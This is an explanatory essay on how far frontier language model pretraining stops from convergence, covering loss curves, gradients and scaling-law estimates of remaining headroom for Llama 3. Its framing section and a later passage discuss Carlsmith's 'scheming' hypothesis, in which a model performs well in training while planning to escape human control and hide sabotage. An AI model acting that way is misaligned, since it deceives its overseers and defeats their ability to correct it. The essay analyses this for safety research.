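# How far frontier language model pretraining stops from convergence

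## What convergence can mean, and why it matters for scheming

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers have the network predict each next fragment of a very large body of text from what comes before, and adjust it to improve its predictions. They stop after a preset amount of text, normally while the predictions are still improving. How far the network then is from the best it could have done is a question about convergence, a word researchers use for several different conditions. The question matters for AI safety because one argument against expecting deceptive AI systems assumes that training removes even small inefficiencies.

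### The vocabulary of pretraining

The network reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. At each position it outputs a probability for every token on the list. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p. The pretraining loss is the average penalty over many positions, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. A network that spread its probability evenly over that list would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the right token typically gets a probability of about 0.135, or one in seven. The loss can't reach zero on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The irreducible loss, written E, is the loss that would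 remain even with unlimited model size and data.

Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns input into output. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text, then the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

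The standard run of Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens. Their dataset held roughly 23 billion tokens, so the run made between five and six full passes through it, or epochs. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero on a planned schedule, which is called learning-rate decay. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments at DeepMind in which the final loss was best when the length of the decay roughly matched the number of training tokens. A snapshot from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than the same model would have reached on a schedule planned to end there.

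Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find it and concluded that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, which used the same compute budget but had 280 billion parameters and about one token per parameter.

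A model that gets more tokens than the compute-optimal number for its size is overtrained. Overtraining is different from overfitting, since an overtrained model may still be improving on text it has never seen. Developers overtrain smaller models because they are cheaper to run after training. Compute-optimal training deliberately stops before convergence. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "Convergence is inefficient", and the DeepMind group agreed, though it disagreed with them about how much text a model needs.

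The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in two ways, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, therefore tracked both the parameters that any one token uses (the active parameters) and the total. A ratio of tokens to parameters means little for such a model unless the reader knows which count it uses.

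### Scheming and the speed argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean behaving well in training in order to gain power later, for goals the developers did not intend. A schemer understands that it is in training, cares about outcomes beyond its current task, and does the task well as a means to those outcomes. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, is aware of its own situation, and was trained with standard methods. Those methods include reinforcement learning after pretraining, and such goals may well arise only in that later stage.

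The speed argument is a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It must work out that good performance in training serves its distant goal, and keep checking whether it is time to escape human control. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage and keep its excuses consistent. All this takes computation that could have gone into the task. The waste might lower the model's performance, which training penalises directly, or the training algorithm might favour faster computation even between models that perform equally well; Carlsmith allows for both. In either case the penalty may be tiny, so the inefficiency can survive if training stops well before convergence. Carlsmith lists "how early you stop training" among the factors that could swamp such differences.

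From there it is a short step to the thought that pretraining, which ends with the loss still falling, must leave plenty of room for a schemer's extra reasoning. The step is too quick. "Still falling" describes the loss, while the speed argument concerns what happens inside the network, and there are at least five conditions that people have in mind when they call a network converged:

1. **Flat curve.** The loss no longer falls noticeably as training goes on.
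2. **Zero gradient.** The gradient, averaged over all the data, is close to zero.
3. **Size limit.** The loss has come down to the size-limited loss, the lowest that a model of this size could approach with unlimited fresh data.
4. **Validation minimum.** The loss on held-out text has bottomed out, and further passes over the training data make it worse. This is overfitting.
5. **Settled computation.** What the network does between input and output has stopped changing.

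Clark and colleagues recognise only two clear cases of converged performance. One is overfitting. The other is a performance curve that stays flat even when plotted against the logarithm of training tokens, which is a much stricter test than flatness on a linear scale. Even their smallest models met neither test.

### A curve that looks flat and is still falling

Take a loss that follows the formula L(t) = 2 + 1/t^0.3, where t is the amount of training in some convenient unit.

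| Training t | Loss | Loss still to be gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 2.501 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 2.126 | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 2.063 | 0.063 |

On a linear plot of a run that ends at t = 1,000, the loss drops steeply at first and then looks almost flat. Over the last tenth of the run it falls by 0.004 nats, less than the thickness of the line on most charts. But it is still 0.126 nats above its floor, about thirty times that amount. A logarithmic time axis, which gives each tenfold increase in training the same width, shows that each such increase halves the remaining gap. Subtracting the floor of 2 from the loss and making both axes logarithmic gives a straight line with slope −0.3, with no bend where training could be said to finish. To get within 0.01 nats of the floor, the run would have to continue to about t = 4.6 million.

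An exponential curve behaves differently. If the gap starts at 1 nat and falls exponentially to the same 0.251 nats at t = 100, it is down to a millionth of a nat by t = 1,000. In that case, a flat-looking plot does mean the gap has almost closed. So a reader can infer little from a level stretch without knowing the shape of the curve.

Real loss curves resemble the power law. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the losses of Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, with a term c/τ^(1/3) plus a separate constant for each model, which they call its saturation loss. Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. After they subtracted the constants, the curves of the different models fell onto one line.

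Researchers dispute why the decline should be so slow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, attribute it to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. They trained a one-layer network to copy the outputs of another whose weights were fixed. As the spread of the learner's scores, β, increases, the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. If the target is sharply peaked, the remaining reducible loss shrinks like 1/β, while the gradient on β shrinks like 1/β². β therefore grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², which makes β³ proportional to τ, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

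With flatter targets, the same network's loss fell roughly exponentially, and the derivation holds only while the learner is much less sharply peaked than its target. In older theories, the power law comes from the text instead, because networks learn common patterns before rare ones. Liu and Gore present their account as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The dispute matters little for reading a loss curve, since both accounts lead to a long, slow tail.

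A plateau at the end of a run can also be misread, because the learning-rate schedule alone can produce it. When decay takes the step size to zero, τ stops growing, and under the fitted formula the loss stops falling, however large the remaining gap.

### Why the gradient is a poor guide

Optimization theory usually defines convergence as reaching a point where the average gradient is zero. At such a point, a small move in any direction leaves the loss unchanged to first order, and plain gradient descent stops. This definition might let us check a training run directly, without arguing about which axes to plot the loss on.

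In practice, the loss can level off without the gradient shrinking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tracked both quantities in a large image classifier and a small language model. During each stretch of constant learning rate, the classifier's loss levelled off while the size of its full-data gradient stayed roughly constant. To check whether training had simply been too short, they ran one version of the classifier for 300 epochs. It made no clear progress after about the fiftieth, and the gradient still did not shrink. The effect was even more pronounced in the language model.

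Their explanation is that the parameters never stop moving. If the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, the optimizer overshoots and keeps moving around a region instead of settling at its lowest point. They illustrate this with the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. Gradient descent settles at a single point with a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.04, which is above the safe threshold of 0.02, it jumps among a few points forever. The loss averaged over time is then constant, even though the gradient is not zero.

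The mismatch also occurs while the loss is still falling. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports a GPT-2 experiment in which the gradient hardly shrank although the optimizer kept making progress. The gradient can even grow, as in a 120-million-parameter run where its size more than doubled towards the end (Defazio, 2025, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*). Defazio attributes the rise to an interaction between the learning-rate schedule, the network's normalisation layers and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step, so a growing gradient in such a run doesn't mean that the model has more left to learn.

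A small gradient also doesn't prove that the loss has little left to fall. In the power-law example, the loss at t = 1,000 falls by only 0.00004 nats per unit of training, but it still has 0.126 nats to fall. The gradient can reach zero for some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, as textbooks expect, but for language models the size of the gradient is weak evidence for or against convergence.

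### The size limit and the validation minimum

The size limit is the relevant standard for judging how much lower a model's loss could have gone. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss above E into a part that even a perfectly trained network would have because its size is finite, and a part due to finite training. The size-limited loss is E plus the first part. Headroom is the difference between the loss at the end of pretraining and the size-limited loss. In the table above, 2 is the size-limited loss and the right-hand column is headroom.

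Researchers have to infer the size-limited loss by extrapolation, because under a power law the loss curve approaches it but never reaches it. The estimate depends on the optimizer that produced the curve as well as on model size, and the same network might have better parameter settings that this optimizer would never find.

The validation minimum depends on the supply of data. If the corpus is larger than the run, every batch is new to the model, so there is nothing to overfit and the training loss is also a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. If the corpus is small and the run repeats it many times, the model starts to memorise it and the held-out loss eventually rises. Larger models need more text to avoid this. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that an eightfold increase in model size requires about five times the data.

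A large network trained on a small corpus can thus reach its minimum validation loss after a few passes, even though that loss is still far above the limit set by its size. Training it further on the same text would raise the validation loss, while training it on new text would lower it. By contrast, a small network with an endless supply of new text may never reach a validation minimum, however close its loss gets to its size limit.

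### Why the lowest loss does not settle the computation

The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, however they compute them. For example, a large network can contain a smaller one exactly, with the spare parameters set to zero or with copies of the smaller network's weights, and both will have the same loss. Reaching the size limit therefore narrows down the network's outputs without determining how it computes them.

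Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that this freedom has practical effects. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and trained networks to fill in missing tokens until they had nearly reached it. When they kept training, the loss could barely fall further, but accuracy on other tasks that reuse the network's internal representations kept rising. This happened in networks of 41 million and 235 million parameters. They also tried adding a training objective meant to damage performance on those other tasks while keeping the pretraining loss the same, and the resulting networks did worse at equal loss.

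They attribute the late improvement to the randomness of small batches, which pushes the parameters towards flatter regions, where the loss changes little if the parameters move. The evidence comes from simplified text, because getting this close to the minimum on real text would have taken too much compute. Still, the network kept changing after it reached the minimum loss, so reaching the minimum does not guarantee that a network will stop changing, at any scale.

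Some of the change is random. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses how batch noise affects a two-layer linear network once its loss is at the minimum. Many parameter settings share that minimum. When noise pushes the network off this set, the gradient pulls it back, so the network only jitters within bounds. Along the set, no gradient opposes the noise, so the network wanders at random and its internal representations drift while its performance stays the same. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of program code, whose behaviour settles while the neurons that produce it keep changing.

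Drift of this sort does not affect the speed argument. If a calculation moves from one group of neurons to another, the network uses as much computation on it as before. A change in the calculations themselves would matter, such as the loss of a chain of reasoning. "Settled computation" therefore has to mean that the network has stopped changing what it computes, and measuring how weights move or neurons shift cannot show whether it has.

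Parts of a network can also settle long before the loss does. *Layer by Layer* (2025) examined checkpoints from the training of the Pythia models and found that the earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase, while the middle layers kept changing the most. A network can reorganise considerably even while its loss falls smoothly. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that in Pythia and OLMo 2, another open model family, the geometry of the internal representations collapsed, then entered an "entropy-seeking" phase and later a "compression-seeking" one, while the loss fell almost without interruption. These broad statistical measures do not identify particular calculations that the networks gained or lost.

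A network whose computation has settled can still be inefficient. Suppose a piece of reasoning uses some layers but has no effect on the output or on anything else the network needs. The loss then creates no pressure to remove it, and only side influences such as weight decay act on it, so it could remain even at the size limit, with no headroom left. If the same reasoning crowds out something useful, it raises the loss, and the gradient can start to act on it as soon as that happens. This may be very early in a run that ends with most of its headroom intact.

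If scheming raises a model's loss by 0.001 nats, then in the power-law example at t = 1,000, ordinary training makes up that much in about 27 further units, under 3% of the run so far, and the headroom is 126 times as large. That ratio doesn't determine whether training removes the extra reasoning behind scheming, because the headroom may consist almost entirely of rare facts and turns of phrase that the model has yet to learn, and learning them need not affect that reasoning. Its removal depends on whether small changes to the parameters can dismantle it, and on how strongly and for how long the gradient favours those changes.

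## Estimates from fitted scaling laws

Researchers estimate headroom by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fitting a curve to the final losses, and calculating the loss the curve approaches as the amount of text grows without limit. This curve, called a scaling law, gives an estimate for any model whose size and token count are public. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the estimated headroom is usually a few hundredths of a nat, and halving it would take several times as much text. The reliability of these estimates depends on the shape of the formula and on which runs were used to fit it.

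### Kaplan's ten per cent

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps by the formula

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

where N_c and S_c are constants. The term in N is the converged loss, which would remain after unlimited steps on unlimited text. The term in S shrinks to nothing as training continues, so it corresponds to headroom.

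Kaplan and colleagues showed that a given compute budget yields the lowest loss when the ratio of the term in S to the converged loss equals the ratio of the two exponents, 0.077/0.76, or about 10%. A compute-efficient run therefore stops about 10% above its converged loss, whatever the budget.

They estimated, without a survey, that models at the time were usually trained to 2% above their converged loss. Training a larger model and stopping 10% above its converged loss reaches the same loss with 2.7 times more parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates, and 65% less compute. The saving comes from skipping the slow end of the training curve. Under their formula, the same model would need about eight times as many steps to reach 2% above its converged loss as to reach 10%.

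The optimum is also shallow. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer can therefore train a somewhat smaller model for longer and reach that loss with little extra compute.

The 10% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the formula has no floor, so the 10% is a percentage of the whole loss, including the part no model could remove. The formula implies that the loss would fall to zero as models grow and train for longer, which the unpredictability of language rules out. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out, and also noticed that two of their trends contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, where the loss would be near 1.7 nats. The formulas must break down at or before that scale.

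### The headroom term in the Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind group behind Chinchilla, put the floor in and counted training tokens, D, instead of steps:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. E and A/N^α add up to the size-limited loss, so B/D^β is the headroom. A/N^α and B/D^β add up to the reducible loss.

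The formula's original fitted constants were faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from one of DeepMind's charts and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

For a compute-optimal model, the exponents alone determine what share of the reducible loss is headroom. The budget fixes the product of N and D, so a model with 1% more parameters gets about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by α% of itself, and the missing tokens raise the data term by β% of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

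α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The headroom is therefore α/(α + β) of the reducible loss, or about 49% with the refitted exponents (0.3478/0.7136). This fraction does not depend on the compute budget, so a compute-optimal model of any size stops training with almost half of its reducible loss still to be removed, but the headroom in nats shrinks as the budget grows.

Chinchilla is close to this. Its size term is 0.081 nats and its headroom is 0.075 nats, which is 48% of the reducible loss. Chinchilla stopped about 4% above its size-limited loss by Kaplan's measure, well below 10%.

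### Llama 3 as a worked example

Meta released Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, in 2024. It trained the 8-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens and the 405-billion-parameter version on 15.6 trillion. Both models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula gives these values:

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 405B |
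|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 1,875 | 39 |
| Size term (nats) | 0.173 | 0.044 |
| Headroom (nats) | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Reducible loss (nats) | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Headroom as a share of reducible loss | 15% | 41% |

The headroom is nearly the same for both models because B/D^β depends only on the number of tokens. The shares differ because the small model's size adds far more to its loss. By this formula, both models are less than 2% above their size-limited losses. Even the 405B model, with only twice Chinchilla's tokens per parameter, was therefore trained closer to convergence than was usual in the practice that Kaplan and colleagues thought wasteful.

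A gain of 0.032 nats would raise the typical probability that the 8B model gives to the right token by about 3%, from 0.132 to 0.137. Such a gain is modest for a small model but large for a big one, judging by how many parameters Meta would have needed to achieve it on the same text. The 8B model would have needed about 14 billion parameters, and the 405B model about 13 trillion, or 33 times its actual size.

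The headroom is proportional to 1/D^β, so halving it takes 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.7, times as many tokens. For the 8B model, that means about 100 trillion tokens, which would lower its loss by 0.016 nats. Cutting the headroom to a tenth takes about 540 times as many tokens as the original run, or 8,000 trillion, and all of them would have to be fresh text because the formula does not cover repetition.

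These numbers are only illustrative for Llama 3, because the constants come from DeepMind's models, text and training methods. DeepMind's vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, while Llama 3's has about 128,000. A token from a larger vocabulary covers more text on average, so losses in nats per token and token counts are not directly comparable between the two families. The largest dataset behind the constants also had only about 318 billion tokens, so the estimate for 15 trillion tokens extrapolates to about 47 times as many.

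### How well the runs determine the constants

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published scatter plot in which each dot was a training run and its colour showed the final loss. They recovered 245 runs and used 240, excluding five with unusually high losses and very few tokens for their size. The colour scale limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats, a third of the headroom their fit implies for Llama 3. The fit averages over many runs, so its error can be smaller than that of a single reading.

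Their constants differ from the originals for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting algorithm also stopped too early because of how it scaled the errors.

The original unrounded constants put the headroom at 0.072 nats for both Llama 3 models, more than twice the refitted value, and imply that halving it would take 11 times as many tokens. The refit is more credible because it matches the recovered losses more closely. It also implies a compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the original constants. The lower ratio agrees with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla and with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

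Statistical error is smaller than that correction. The standard error of β is 0.02. If the runs determine the data term accurately at 100 billion tokens, changing β by 0.02 changes the estimate at 15 trillion tokens by about 10%.

The method of counting parameters also matters little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's stated model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by its architecture tables. It refits the law under three ways of counting, and none of the five constants changes significantly.

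They then deliberately distorted the model sizes by adding or subtracting a constant number of parameters, up to nearly the size of the smallest model. This moved α anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897, but B and β stayed within their error bars. The headroom in nats depends only on B and β, so that estimate seems robust to such errors. Its share of reducible loss is less certain, because those extreme values of α would put it anywhere from about 35% to 57% at the compute-optimal point.

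### Why runs at a single ratio cannot show headroom

A more serious problem arises when all the runs in a fit have the same number of tokens per parameter, as they do when a laboratory tests only the ratio it plans to use. Model size and token count then rise together, so the fit can't separate their effects on the loss.

Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the Chinchilla law merges the two terms:

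L = E + (A + B/20^0.35)/N^0.35

The runs determine only the sum in brackets. If it is 1,000, A could be 1,000 and B zero, which would leave the models no headroom, or A could be zero and B about 2,850, which would make all of the reducible loss headroom. Both versions predict the same loss for every model trained at that ratio, but at Llama 3 8B's 1,875 tokens per parameter, the second predicts about a fifth as much reducible loss as the first.

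Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, but they are often close. The exponents fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues differ by 0.018. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that for runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, the ill-conditioning of the estimates of A and B grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Halving the gap quadruples the ill-conditioning, which measures how strongly small errors in the losses distort A and B.

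They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. Some designs used 12 fixed ratios, and others let the ratios vary freely. Across four versions of the scaling law, fits to the freely varied runs predicted the losses of held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. The models are tiny by current standards, but the algebra is the same at any size.

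Kricheli and colleagues worked out how widely the ratios must spread for a fit to separate the two terms, then applied this test to 24 published designs. Thirteen failed, including three that used only one ratio. Most of the thirteen fell short by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues took to mean that the fit determines the split between the terms weakly, not that it is useless. DeepMind's original design passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

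The Chinchilla runs are a reasonable basis for estimating headroom, but many later sets of runs are not. Even with suitable runs, the fitted formula can be wrong. Llama 3 8B's ratio of training tokens to parameters is more than five times the highest in the Chinchilla runs, so the estimate for that model depends heavily on the formula.

### When model size and data interact

The Chinchilla law adds the size term and the data term, so extra text lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model and a large one. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues tested that assumption at Meta. They used 404 runs from an earlier project called Farseer, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens, and 134 of their own, called SK-Grid, with up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens.

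Before choosing a formula, Farseer estimated from neighbouring runs how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. Under an additive law, which has separate terms for model size and data, the benefit would be the same at every size. Across most of the Farseer grid, extra data lowered the loss more in larger models. The additive law's errors were also largest where size and data were most out of balance, as they are in a heavily overtrained model like Llama 3 8B.

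They proposed a formula with one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. On the two main sets of runs, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. Headroom is then no longer a single term. It is the whole expression minus its value with unlimited data:

headroom = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k − (A/N^α)^k

When k is below 1, a given B/D^β adds more to the loss if A/N^α is small, so larger models have more headroom for the same number of tokens. The compute-optimal condition is unchanged, because raising the bracket to a power does not move its minimum. At the compute-optimal point, the headroom's share of the reducible loss becomes 1 − (β/(α + β))^k. With the SK-Grid constants, this share is about 21%, compared with 52% when the additive law is fitted to the same runs. Part of the difference arises because the new formula also gives a much lower E, which makes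 the reducible loss larger.

Applying both SK-Grid fits to Llama 3 shows how much the choice of formula matters. The estimates below are rough because they use the published constants, which Videau and colleagues rounded.

| Formula fitted to SK-Grid | Headroom, 8B (nats) | Headroom, 405B (nats) | Tokens needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.058 | 0.058 | 9 times as many for both |
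| With interaction | 0.024 | 0.114 | 3 times (8B), 4 times (405B) |

SK-Grid matches Llama 3 better than DeepMind's runs do in one respect, because its models use the Llama 3 vocabulary. Allowing for interaction cuts the small model's estimated headroom by more than half and doubles the large model's. It also reduces the extra training needed to remove a given share of the headroom. On this fit, the 405B model would gain about 0.057 nats from four times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla refit puts its total headroom at only 0.031 nats.

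The evidence for the new formula is good but uneven. When Videau and colleagues predicted three SK-Grid runs with larger models and more data than any run in the fit, the average error fell from 5.17% with the additive law to 0.70% with the new formula. On seven such runs from Farseer, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On the recovered DeepMind measurements, k was about 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning between the sets of runs may partly explain why the interaction is stronger in some sets than in others.

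Even a successful prediction of the loss leaves headroom uncertain. An error of 5% on a loss of 2 nats is 0.1 nats, more than most of the estimates above, and 0.70% is still 0.014 nats. The predictions are also for losses at the end of finite runs, while headroom depends on the loss the curve would eventually reach, which the data barely constrain. On Farseer the new formula lowered the fitted E from 0.45 to 0.03, but Videau and colleagues don't believe the floor has really vanished. They explain that k and E can compensate for each other, because none of their runs came close to levelling off. Over the range anyone has measured, a loss that falls slowly for a very long time looks like one that is approaching a higher floor.

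### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Choosing a formula does not determine its constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) assumes the additive law and looks for different sets of constants that fit the same runs equally well. It uses four published sets of runs, including one from the Llama 3 project and the recovered Chinchilla data.

For each set, they first ran the standard fitting procedure, which starts a search from many points and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that fit the runs at least as well, and picked those with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

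Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure stopped before finding the best fit. Its fitting errors were between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so a better search would exclude some of the alternatives. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example in which they could prove how close each fit was to the best one, and two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 74.6.

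They did not calculate headroom, and their forecasts keep data at 20 tokens per parameter as model size grows. Loss also changes so slowly with compute that a wide range in compute can correspond to a narrow range in loss. Their result therefore can't be turned into an error bar for the Llama 3 figures, but it shows that using Meta's own runs instead of DeepMind's would not necessarily make the answer precise.

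Similarly, two fits to the Chinchilla data describe the measured runs well but give different values of E and B. Videau and colleagues fitted the additive law to the recovered runs, holding back the largest for testing, and got E = 1.91 and B of about 13,000. Besiroglu and colleagues got E = 1.82 and B of about 2,100.

The fits discussed here put the headroom of Llama 3 8B between 0.02 and 0.07 nats, and that of the 405B model between 0.03 and 0.11. The true values could lie outside those ranges, since the fits weren't chosen to cover all the possibilities. But the order of magnitude is still informative, because every fit places both models well over a thousandth of a nat, and well under half a nat, from their size limits.

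### Why the loss might follow a power law

All these estimates assume that the loss keeps falling as a power law far beyond the fitted data. A theory of why the loss follows a power law would give this assumption some support, and two studies from 2026 trace the pattern to the text itself.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from how far back in the text a model can learn to use context. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^b. In a dataset of D tokens, random fluctuations of about 1/√D hide any weaker correlation. Setting the correlation equal to the fluctuations gives the longest distance at which the model can learn anything, which grows as D^(1/(2b)).

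The prediction also depends on how much a longer context helps. Given the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor roughly as 1/n^g. If we substitute the longest usable distance for n, we predict that the excess loss falls as 1/D^(g/(2b)). Both b and g are properties of the text, so the prediction requires no fitting to the scaling curve.

The two exponents were measured on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Measuring g required trained language models, since counting every possible context directly is infeasible, but different architectures gave consistent values. The predicted loss exponents were 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, and models trained from scratch on datasets of different sizes matched them within the margins of error.

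Those exponents are much smaller than the 0.366 in the Chinchilla refit, but the two kinds of exponent aren't directly comparable. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their curves without first subtracting a floor, which makes any decline look slower on logarithmic axes. Taken at face value, their exponents would make headroom far harder to remove, and halving it would take about 40 times as much text with an exponent of 0.185. Even with their largest datasets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. They leave open whether the same mechanism still limits models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

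The second study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token of a fixed validation text. The loss on a typical token stayed high for a while, dropped within a fairly short stretch, and then levelled off. Models trained with different random seeds learned the same token at about the same point in training.

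The drops had similar shapes, but their timing varied greatly. Many came early and progressively fewer came later, with the number falling as a power law. When Wang and colleagues gave every token the same average drop and kept only the timing, they reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the training step, in more than 110 runs altogether.

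The slope of any curve made of many short drops will mostly reflect when the drops occur, so the reconstruction is less surprising than it may seem. The finding that the drops are short and alike is more informative, because it counts against the idea that each prediction improves gradually along its own power law. The fits also impose an S-shaped curve on noisy data. Wang and colleagues use that shape as a convenient description and don't claim it is exact.

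A further experiment supports the claim that timing matters. The researchers used a small mixture-of-experts model to estimate when the tokens in a large sample of training text would be learned. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the passages whose tokens were expected to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

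If this account is right, a model that stops early has learned most predictions about as well as it ever will and has not started on others, rather than falling slightly short on all of them. Its headroom then consists largely of predictions it would have learned with more training. However, a model of that size could never learn some of the remaining predictions, no matter how long it trained, and those belong to the size term. Neither theory shows where the boundary between these two groups lies. Cagnetta and colleagues deliberately kept model size from being a constraint, and Wang and colleagues varied size only at a fixed budget of 10 billion tokens.

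## Loss curves and token counts from large training runs

The fitted laws are based on models much smaller than the ones companies deploy. Large training runs can help check these laws, because developers of open-weight models usually report how many tokens they used, and a few also publish the loss. Where such evidence exists, the models were still improving when training stopped. It is harder to tell how much more they could have improved, because the loss also responds to the learning rate and to changes in the training text.

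### Llama 3 and the hundredfold claim

Meta trained Llama 3 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and meant only the largest to be compute-optimal. To choose its size, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² arithmetic operations, found the best size at each budget, and fitted a power law relating the budget to the number of training tokens for the best model. For the large model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the largest in the experiments, the power law predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

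An extrapolation this long is sensitive to small errors. The law's published exponent of 0.53 gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, while an exponent of about 0.538 gives 16.55 trillion. However, Meta expected a misjudgement to raise the loss only slightly, because the loss varied less around the best model size as the compute budget grew.

The 8B and 70B models received about 15 trillion tokens each, far more than the compute-optimal amount. The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* quotes a Meta blog post saying that both models "continued to improve log-linearly" up to that point. Log-linear improvement means that each doubling of the training text brings the same gain. In that sentence, Meta doesn't specify whether the gain was in loss or in benchmark scores. If it was in loss, the pattern can't last, because equal gains would eventually take the loss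 below the minimum that a model of that size can reach.

Over a few doublings, though, a power law looks almost log-linear. With the Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the 8B model's loss falls by 0.012 nats between 3.75 and 7.5 trillion tokens and by 0.009 between 7.5 and 15 trillion, and it would fall by 0.007 with one more doubling. Gains that shrink this slowly are easy to mistake for constant ones on a chart. Meta's statement is therefore good evidence that the models could still improve, but not that they could improve much.

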